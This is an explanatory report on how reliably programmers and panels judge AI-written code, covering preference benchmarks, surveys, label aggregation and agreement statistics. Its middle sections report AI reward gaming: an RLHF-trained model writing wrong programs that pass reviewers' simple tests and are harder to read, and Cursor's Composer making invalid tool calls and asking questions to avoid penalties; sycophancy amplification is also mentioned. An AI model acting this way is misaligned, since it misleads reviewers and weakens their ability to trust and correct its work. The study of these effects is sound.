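Programmers did much better when they could compare a correct program with an incorrect one. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built CodePrefBench, a benchmark in which each task offers two programs for the same request. The 660 tasks about correctness paired a human-written solution with an AI-written one that had failed a test. Another 352 tasks paired a faster program with a slower one. In the last 207 tasks with a known answer, an automatic analyser had found a security weakness in one program, and the other was a version repaired by GPT-4o.

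Eighteen developers did the labelling, three for each task, and nearly all of them had more than two years' experience. Their majority verdicts scored 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. Liu and colleagues gave half a point for each undecided verdict, so these scores mix mistakes with ties. From the margins they report, we can work out the separate shares:

| Task | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Published score |
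|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

The developers scored lowest on security, but they usually called the two programs equally secure and rarely picked the wrong one. When they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time, compared with 93% for correctness and 78% for efficiency. So they picked the wrong program far more often when judging efficiency than when judging security, even though their published score for efficiency was higher.

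A developer can be confident that two programs are equally secure and still be wrong. Someone who doesn't know that a library function is dangerous may see no problem in either program and report a tie with confidence. No developer reported low confidence on any kind of task. For security, 80.8% of the confidence ratings were "high" and the rest were "very high". The paper reports no level between "low" and "high", so a moderately doubtful developer may have had no suitable answer.

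Several language models from 2024 scored above 95% on the security tasks, which suggests that a judge with the right knowledge could see the weaknesses. But GPT-4o had written the safer version in every pair, so the models may also have favoured its style. The developers were much better at judging correctness than those models, the best of which scored 68.9%. Models have since improved so much that this comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

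Each developer took an average of 6.8 minutes for a correctness task and about nine for an efficiency or security task, while Kaufman and colleagues' participants took about two minutes for each assertion. The developers noted that they could check correctness by testing the programs by hand, but needed specialist knowledge to judge efficiency and security. Because they had more time and could test the programs, and each task had three developers, we would expect higher accuracy even if choosing between two programs were no easier than judging one.

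### Why a pair is easier

Choosing between two programs is easier than judging one alone, partly because the reviewer knows that one of the two is wrong. Someone who tends to accept plausible code will accept many faulty programs when they see them one at a time, but has to reject one program in each pair.

We can see how much this matters with the error rates from the assertion experiment. Suppose a reviewer who accepts 73.9% of correct code and 51.0% of incorrect code sees one of each and judges them independently:

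- In 36% of pairs, the reviewer accepts only the correct one and chooses it.
- In 13%, the reviewer accepts only the incorrect one and chooses that.
- In the remaining 51%, the reviewer accepts both or neither, and tosses a coin.

The reviewer chooses the incorrect code in about 39% of pairs, although they would have accepted it 51% of the time by itself. The rate is lower only because they can no longer accept everything, not because they have become better at reading code.

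Second, the differences between the programs show the reviewer where to look. A reviewer who reads only the faulty `median` function has to think of even-length lists unprompted, but one who also sees the patched version will wonder what its extra branch is for. One test with four numbers then shows which version is right. Similarly, a reviewer checking an assertion like the one for `common` might see another version that removes duplicates from `a` and wonder why.

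In practice, programmers who review AI-written code usually see only one version and have no guarantee that a correct one exists. The 84.9% is therefore weak evidence of how often they would be right when deciding whether to merge the code.

### ChatGPT's answers in 2023

An older study suggests that being able to run code doesn't prevent many of these mistakes. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They then asked 12 people, 11 of them students, to rate ChatGPT's answers and human answers to a selection of eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly.

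Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They could run the code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or give it to ChatGPT. All of them tested code from at least one answer, and they could usually tell which answers were ChatGPT's, but they still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Some of the errors were in the explanations, so running the code wouldn't have exposed them.

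When Kabir and colleagues asked participants what had misled them, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and complete, readable answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors. With only 12 participants, they could easily have missed a real link.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. That figure is less alarming given that ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so choosing among its answers at random would have produced an incorrect one about 63% of the time. The study is better evidence that fluent explanations can mislead people than of how often programmers accept wrong answers from current models.

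### What programmers say about their own checking

Surveys can cover habits that short experiments miss, but they rely on what programmers report. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants, most of them software engineers. Of these, 25% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, 44.8% said they read the code but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skim it or run it straight away.

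The most common check was to run the code and look at the output, which 73.3% said they do. About 66% trace the logic in their heads, 26.7% use unit tests (small automatic tests of individual parts of a program), and 20.7% ask a colleague to review the code. All but one of the 116 programmers had accepted AI-written code at least once and later found a subtle bug in it. This doesn't measure how often programmers accept faulty code, because they weren't asked how much AI-written code they had accepted in total, and they couldn't report bugs they hadn't found.

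Respondents who said they read carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, with a correlation of −0.53. Careful reading may well be the cause, but both measures are self-reported. Latif and colleagues point out that general conscientiousness could explain part of the link. People who consider themselves careful may also remember fewer of their mistakes.

Experience mattered more in this survey than in the experiments. Among respondents with up to seven years' experience, between 10% and 13% said they read every line thoroughly, compared with 50% of those with eight to 15 years and 53% of those with more. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the experiments. Kaufman and colleagues' participants mostly had ten years' experience or less, so few of them would have been in the group where thorough reading is common. Experienced programmers might also check more code at work without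 being better at spotting faults, or they might be more inclined to say they read everything. To find out, researchers would have to give experienced and newer programmers the same faulty code under ordinary working conditions.

Programmers may not check code the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving a change written by AI than one written by a person. If they were still somewhat unsure about a change, 43.9% said they would block it if it was AI-written, compared with 19.4% if it was human-written. But *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, found that reviewers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written without reviewing it any more thoroughly. The paper describes a gap between what reviewers intended and what they did.

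Programmers also accept code for reasons other than believing it is correct. Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers build a small web application with their usual AI tools. Some read every file before running anything, while others checked the finished pages without reading the code. One developer, a recent graduate, accepted output he had doubts about because he had already paid for the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and planned to fix any bugs later. A record of accepted changes would count his decision as approval, though he might have answered "unsure" if a survey had asked whether the code was correct.

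## Can training on human approval make wrong code harder to catch?

When programmers approve faulty code, companies may use those approvals to train the next model. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, or pick the better of two, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments. The first model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

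Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to find. They ran one experiment on questions about long texts and another on programming.

### The programming experiment

The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with about 34 tests each. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning and compared the programs it wrote before and after this second stage.

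The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they simulated one. In a pilot study, reviewers had relied heavily on their own tests, which used simple inputs and averaged 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, those that the model's earlier programs passed most often. A program met the gold label's standard only if it passed all the tests.

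Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs for 250 problems. The researchers had hired 20 people and dropped those who cheated or were careless in a trial round. The students had up to ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and didn't know which version of the model had written the code. They rated their confidence that the program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the payment scheme discouraged them from answering 50%. Only 75% and 100% counted as approval, so the researchers treated 50%, or "unsure", as a rejection.

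After the training, reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but correctness barely improved. They also made more mistakes:

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that reviewers accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 of the 250. This restriction matters because false acceptance can rise even when a model is simply getting better. Imagine a reviewer who catches every program that fails a simple test and misses all other faults:

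| Out of 100 programs | Correct | Wrong, fails a simple test | Wrong, passes simple tests | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| If training repairs 20 obvious failures | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| If training only hides 20 obvious failures | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |

If training fixes the obvious failures, the reviewer still accepts 20 wrong programs, but these make up a larger share of the wrong programs left. If training only hides the obvious failures, the reviewer accepts 40. The experiment looks more like the second case, because correctness hardly changed and the comparison used the same problems.

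With ten reviewers, the size of the effect is uncertain. Nine of them made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, and a test comparing each reviewer's two error rates gave p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If training made no difference and each reviewer were equally likely to do better or worse, at least nine of the ten would move in the same direction about 2% of the time. So these reviewers probably did get worse, but a repeat could easily find a much smaller rise than 14 points.

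Lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the reviewers missed faults. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on each of the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. But both averages are close to the ten-minute limit, so many reviewers probably ran short of time, and we can't tell from the experiment how many of the faults they would have found with an hour.

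Reviewers had some doubts about the wrong programs they accepted. Most of the extra approvals after the model's training came with 75% confidence, not 100%. Wen and colleagues suggest that reviewers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### How wrong programs got past the reviewers

Wen and colleagues read the reviewers' explanations and found three ways in which the trained model's errors had become harder to catch.

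First, its wrong programs often passed every test the reviewer wrote, usually three to five of them, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. One reviewer ran four tests, saw them all pass, and was 100% confident in a program that passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The model had never seen the reviewers' tests, but its training had rewarded programs for handling simple inputs, and the reviewers also chose simple inputs.

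The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named functions that each do one part of the job) and more complicated branching. For one problem, the earlier model had put the main decision in a function called `check`, where reviewers could easily find the error. The trained model used nested loops and if-statements instead. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the program passed. On the official tests, it scored 26.8%, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

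The last change was that the trained model made fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first. Many reviewers began by searching for code that might break at the edge of a list. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue, when tickets cost 25 roubles and each customer pays with a 25, 50 or 100 rouble note. The earlier model's program contained this line:

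```python
if b[i-1] == 25 and b[i-2] == 25:
```

The line reads the notes of the two previous customers, who don't exist for the first person in the queue. Reviewers easily spotted this and rejected the program. Wen and colleagues say the line would raise an out-of-range error, but in Python `b[-1]` means the last item of a list, so for the first customer it would read a note from the back of the queue, which is also wrong. The trained model's program was wrong too, but none of its lines looked as suspicious, and it passed all five tests the reviewer wrote.

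These explanations are plausible, but apart from the readability measurements, the evidence for them consists of selected examples. We don't know how much each contributed to the rise in false acceptance.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on another model that had been deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

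### Reviewers share blind spots

To check that the simulated reward resembled human judgement, Wen and colleagues measured how closely different judgements of the programs were correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match:

| Compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.63 |
| The simulated reward and a reviewer | 0.59 |
| True correctness and a reviewer | 0.49 |

So whether a program passed two easy tests predicted a reviewer's answer better than whether it was correct.

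The correlation between reviewers also suggests that they make the same mistakes. If each reviewer's answers had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and their mistakes were independent, the correlation between two reviewers would be 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The actual figure is 0.63, so a program that fools one reviewer will probably fool the next. A model can therefore gain approval in training by learning to write the kinds of wrong program that reviewers tend to miss. It would gain little from this if every reviewer missed different faults. Shared mistakes also mean that a second reviewer with similar habits helps less than one might hope.

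### Was the training realistic?

The simulated reward is the main reason to doubt that the result applies to ordinary RLHF. It correlates with reviewers' answers nearly as well as those answers correlate with each other, but it had no penalty for messy code, which a reviewer may reject. Training on real ratings might therefore have kept the programs more readable. The experiment shows only what happens when developers train a model on weak tests and then ask people to check its work.

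In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique based on the study's code. They found that the training software had cut off the ends of about a third of the programming problems given to the model. It had also limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. That limit may have taught the model to write dense code that fitted, which is another possible explanation for the less readable programs. The limit doesn't explain as well why the programs passed the reviewers' tests, since the reward directly favoured passing them.

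The critique is more damaging to the question-answering experiment. The reward model was never given the text that the questions were about, and in more than 85% of cases the model being trained received too little of it to work out the answer. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts, switched to a newer model and changed the prompts. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the added text but kept the other changes, accuracy fell sharply, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

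According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they made the reward flawed on purpose, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That's a reasonable defence of the weak reward, but it's less convincing for the cut-off texts, which the original paper doesn't mention. The programming result is weaker than it first looked, but nobody in this exchange has refuted it, because Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming training or the human reviews in either experiment.

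For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the model again, this time rewarding only programs that passed all the tests, and had people review its answers to 160 of the problems. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had under the weak reward. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

### Better rewards may not be enough

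Rewarding only correct answers can still make a model's work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

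This seems to conflict with the comparison by Wen and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Code has to run, so confused code often fails. In the maths experiment only the final answer earned a reward, so a model could write almost anything before it. The maths reviewers also had much less time.

Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded solutions that were both correct and convincing to a smaller model, which they trained to spot errors. People could check the resulting solutions about as well as those from before any reinforcement learning, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only on correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this loss of accuracy, in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. The rewriting didn't reduce accuracy, but the researchers haven't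 yet measured how much it helps people.

### Do models learn to exploit weak tests?

A model can produce more convincing errors without learning any new way to mislead people. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks, using about three tests per task in one version and about 105 in the other. With three tests, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set both early and late in training. That share should have grown if the model were learning to exploit the weak tests. Only about half of these programs were really wrong, and in some of the others the extra tests were at fault. The model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training.

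Training on weak tests also did little measurable harm to the model's ability. On new tasks, the model trained with more tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher. Results were broadly similar for two other small models.

These results are evidence against the idea that weak tests quickly teach a model new tricks. They don't contradict the rise in false acceptance, because Zhang had no human reviewers and used a less extreme reward than one based on two tests chosen for being easy. Training can also make errors harder to catch just by favouring the plausible ones a model already makes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they're wrong. Training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-reward answers before training.

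Other researchers have found more harm from weak tests. In experiments for *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), adding problems whose tests accepted wrong solutions could make training produce a worse model or collapse. Such tests remain common. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents, about a quarter of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

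### Training on what developers keep

Some companies now train on programmers' responses to a model's code at work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns its users' reactions into rewards for its coding model, Composer. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison with users, the new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

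Composer also learned to earn reward without writing better code. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

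Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. That's probably true of faults that show up quickly, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and a subtle bug may take much longer to appear. Developers may also keep code they doubt, like the graduate in Latif and colleagues' study who had already paid for it. Cursor's figures don't include the share of kept edits that were correct, so we can't tell whether the extra 2.28% came from better code or from errors that users hadn't noticed yet.

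## How are several labels turned into one verdict?

One reviewer is often wrong, so the obvious remedy is to ask several. This requires a rule for combining their labels into a single verdict, and the choice of rule can affect the verdict as much as the labels do.

Suppose five programmers judge the same piece of code and answer "correct", "correct", "unsure", "unsure" and "incorrect". Five common rules treat these labels as follows:

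| Rule | How it works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict majority | A label wins if more than half of all the reviewers give it | None, because no label has three votes |
| Plurality | The most common label wins | A tie between "correct" and "unsure" |
| Unanimity | Every reviewer has to give the same label | None |
| Majority without unsure labels | Researchers drop the unsure labels, and a label wins if more than half of the remaining reviewers give it | Correct, by two votes to one |
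| Most severe label | The worst label for the code wins, with "incorrect" worse than "unsure" and "unsure" worse than "correct" | Incorrect |

Researchers should choose the rule, and a way to break ties, before they see the labels. Otherwise they can pick whichever rule gives the answer they hoped for. A rule that drops unsure labels should also require a minimum number of definite ones. Without a minimum, one "correct" and four "unsure" labels would give the verdict "correct" based on a single reviewer's judgment.

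The choice of rule greatly affects how many patches get a verdict. In the study by Le and colleagues, all five developers agreed on 118 of the 189 patches, while a majority agreed on 187.

### When a majority beats one reviewer

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes between two answers, one of them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two assumptions: every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If both hold, the majority becomes more accurate as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

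For example, take three independent reviewers who are each right 75% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, which is also 42.2%. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 84.4%. The same method gives the other figures in this table:

| Each reviewer is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
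|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 84.4% | 89.6% | 95.1% |
| 49% of the time | 48.5% | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| 10% of the time | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Adding two reviewers to a panel of three shows why 50% is the dividing line. The new reviewers can change the verdict only when the first three split two to one and both new reviewers agree with the minority. If each reviewer is right 75% of the time, the additions correct a wrong verdict in 7.9% of cases and overturn a right one in 2.6%, so the majority's accuracy rises by about five percentage points. For any individual accuracy *p*, the ratio of helpful changes to harmful ones is *p* to 1 − *p*, so extra reviewers help when *p* is above one half and do harm when it is below.

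The lower two rows matter for code review. In the assertion experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers caught 49.0% of incorrect assertions on average, but only 10% of programmers caught the incorrect assertion about shared elements. If five such programmers voted on that assertion, the majority would catch the fault less than 1% of the time.

### How many objections should it take to reject code?

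Reviewers usually have one error rate for correct code and another for incorrect code, and voting can improve one while making the other slightly worse. The next table assumes three independent reviewers with the average error rates from the assertion experiment:

| Reject the code if | Incorrect code caught | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| the only reviewer objects | 49.0% | 26.1% |
| at least one of three objects | 86.7% | 59.6% |
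| at least two of three object | 48.5% | 16.9% |
| all three object | 11.8% | 1.8% |

Compared with one reviewer, a majority vote of three reviewers rejects much less correct code but catches no more faults. Taking the most severe label as the verdict, so that a single objection rejects the code, catches most of the faults but also rejects more than half of the correct code.

This can be a sensible trade. OpenAI made it when building SWE-bench Verified, a set of checked benchmark tasks. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers scored each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague, and again on whether its tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the highest of the three scores on each question and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3. Together with a check for other major problems, this removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that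 it had probably discarded good tasks too, but it still had enough left for the benchmark, whereas a team deciding whether to merge one patch doesn't have hundreds of others to use instead.

Even this rule can't catch a flaw that every reviewer misses. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that the remaining tasks still had some of the problems the developers had screened for.

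### Why reviewers miss the same faults

Condorcet's theorem assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even people who never communicate can make the same mistakes if they share evidence, ways of thinking or working conditions. Code reviewers usually read the same description and have learned similar habits. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, reviewers relied on a few simple tests.

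An average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time on 80 ordinary programs, but only 15% of the time on 20 misleading ones. Their average accuracy is 75%, so Condorcet's calculation predicts 89.6% for a majority of five. But the majority is right on about 99% of the ordinary programs and 3% of the misleading ones, or 79.8% overall. With more reviewers, the majority's accuracy stays close to 80%, because a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong about the misleading programs.

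More generally, according to the encyclopedia, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer. Condorcet's two assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together. We can treat reviewers' mistakes as independent if we consider each kind of program separately, but then most reviewers will be wrong about some kinds.

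Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared mistakes cost a panel of nine language models from seven companies. The models, from 2024 and 2025, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes:

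effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's. For nine models it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At this correlation, no number of models would be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent judges. In the example with 20 misleading programs, the correlation is 0.48, so the five reviewers are equivalent to about 1.7.

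The panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. If the models had kept their individual error rates but made their mistakes independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

These results come from models judging sentences, and programmers judging code may differ. Kohli's figures for human annotators were higher, from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset, so people may share fewer mistakes than models. But the gold labels also came from people, which could make human errors look more independent than they are. These data include no comparable figure for code. There, a reviewer who checks in a different way, for instance by testing unusual inputs, could add more information than several who all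 read the code.

### Measuring agreement

Before they rely on a set of labels, researchers usually measure how often the reviewers agree. Some agreement happens by chance. Two reviewers who each call 90% of code correct without reading it will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

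Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Chance agreement is the product of the two reviewers' shares of "correct" labels plus the product of their shares of "incorrect" labels.

The table below shows the expected results for two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. They label two collections of 100 programs:

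| | 50 correct, 50 incorrect | 95 correct, 5 incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 41 | 77 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 41 | 5 |
| They disagree | 18 | 18 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
| "Correct" labels from each reviewer | 50% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 50% | 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 75.9% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The reviewers are equally accurate and agree equally often in both collections, yet kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.25. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) discuss this effect, known as the paradox of kappa, and conclude that good labels don't require a high score. The low score is still informative. In the second collection, each reviewer calls 14 programs incorrect, and on average fewer than five of them are. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the "incorrect" labels, even though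 the reviewers are right 90% of the time.

A high kappa doesn't prove that reviewers are accurate, either. If two reviewers run the same three tests on the faulty `median` function, and none of the tests uses an even-length list, both will call it correct. Reviewers who worked this way on every program would make identical mistakes and have a kappa of 1.

Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 programs, a kappa of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.49 to 0.79. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, which Le and colleagues reproduce, 0.49 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.79 as "substantial".

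Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers who have labelled the same items. For larger groups, researchers often average it over all pairs. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers and allows for missing labels, which is useful when each programmer judges only part of a collection. It compares labels in pairs within each piece of code:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

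A piece of code with five labels gives ten pairs of labels, while one with three labels gives only three pairs. Alpha weights the pairs so that pieces with many labels don't dominate, and it leaves out any piece with only one label. It calculates chance agreement from all the reviewers' labels pooled, while kappa uses each reviewer's labels separately.

Researchers can treat "unsure" as a label or as a missing answer. For the five labels at the start, treating it as a label gives ten pairs, two of which agree, one on "correct" and one on "unsure". Treating it as missing leaves three pairs, one of which agrees. Le and colleagues kept "unknown" as a category for kappa but ignored it for alpha, so their two scores measure slightly different things. Ignoring unsure labels can make agreement look better than it is, because it removes labels mainly from the code that reviewers found hard.

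### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

Majority voting gives every reviewer the same weight, which is a poor choice if one is much better than the others. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority verdict is right only 79.2% of the time, so asking the best reviewer alone would be better.

If we knew everyone's error rates, we could weigh their labels accordingly. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that is easy to restate for code. Only 20% of the programs in a collection are correct, and three reviewers judge one of them:

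| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "correct" when the code is correct | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Says "correct" when the code is incorrect | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Label for this program | correct | correct | incorrect |

If the program is correct, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% of programs that are correct gives 0.00975. If the program is incorrect, the same calculation gives 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. So the probability that the program is correct is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though two of the three reviewers approved it.

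Usually nobody knows the error rates, because nobody has the gold labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together. Their problem was medical, since several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. For code, the method works like this:

1. Start with a provisional verdict on every program, such as the majority verdict.
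2. Treat those verdicts as true, and count how often each reviewer accepted correct code and how often they accepted incorrect code.
3. Use those rates, and the share of programs that are correct, to recalculate the probability that each program is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the verdicts, until the numbers stop changing.

Imagine that Ana, Ben and Chloe label 20 programs, of which eight are correct and 12 are faulty. Ana is always right. Ben and Chloe accept all the correct programs, but each also accepts five faulty ones. The last two columns count the programs with each set of labels, first if Ben and Chloe mostly miss different faults, and then if they miss the same five:

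| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mostly different faults | Same five faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | correct | 8 | 8 |
| incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | 4 | 7 |
| incorrect | incorrect | correct | 3 | 0 |
| incorrect | correct | incorrect | 3 | 0 |
| incorrect | correct | correct | 2 | 5 |

When the faults mostly differ, the majority is wrong about the two programs that only Ana rejected. If the majority verdicts are treated as true, ten programs are correct and ten are incorrect. Ana then seems to have rejected two of the ten correct programs, and Ben and Chloe each seem to have accepted three of the ten incorrect ones. For each of the two disputed programs, step 3 compares 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 if the program is correct with 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 if it is incorrect, which gives a 69% probability that it is correct. That probability falls to 53% and then 43% in the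 next two rounds, and keeps falling towards zero. The method ends with the right verdict on all 20 programs without using any gold labels.

It can do this because the final estimates are consistent with each other. If Ben and Chloe each miss five of 12 faulty programs independently, we would expect them to miss about two of the same programs, which matches the number that only Ana rejected.

The method fails when Ben and Chloe miss the same five faults. The majority verdict on those five programs is "correct", so in step 2 Ben and Chloe appear to have made no mistakes. Step 3 then gives the same verdicts, and later rounds don't change them. Ana appears to have rejected five of 13 correct programs, so the method would also give her labels less weight on other code, although she was the only reviewer who was right about those five.

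### When the estimates can't be trusted

The example fails because the method assumes that, once we know whether a program is correct, knowing one reviewer's label doesn't help us predict another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality, though the method has still proved very useful. The method can't correct the verdicts of a panel whose members share most of their mistakes. In Kohli's experiment, the Dawid-Skene method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the gold labels.

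The method also assumes that a reviewer has the same error rates on every program, however difficult. An extension called GLAD drops this assumption. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability that a reviewer labels an item correctly:

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*ab*</sup>)

Here *a* is the reviewer's ability and *b* is how easy the item is. When *b* is zero, even an excellent reviewer has only a 50% chance of being right. GLAD can therefore account for code on which reviewers are guessing. It helps much less with code that fools most reviewers, because the labels for a misleading faulty program can look just like those for an easy correct one.

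Small samples are another problem. In the assertion experiment, each programmer judged ten assertions, about half of them incorrect, so an estimate of how often one programmer misses faults would be based on about five answers. Estimates of exactly 0% or 100%, like some of those for Ana, Ben and Chloe, are common in samples this small. Passonneau and Carpenter added a small fraction to each count to keep the calculation stable.

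The method needs at least three reviewers, however many programs they label. With two reviewers and two possible labels, the answers provide three independent proportions, but the method has to estimate five numbers, namely two error rates for each reviewer and the share of programs that are correct. Three reviewers provide seven proportions for seven unknowns. Even then, the labels would fit equally well if every "correct" program were really incorrect and the reviewers were usually wrong, so we have to assume that most reviewers do better than chance.

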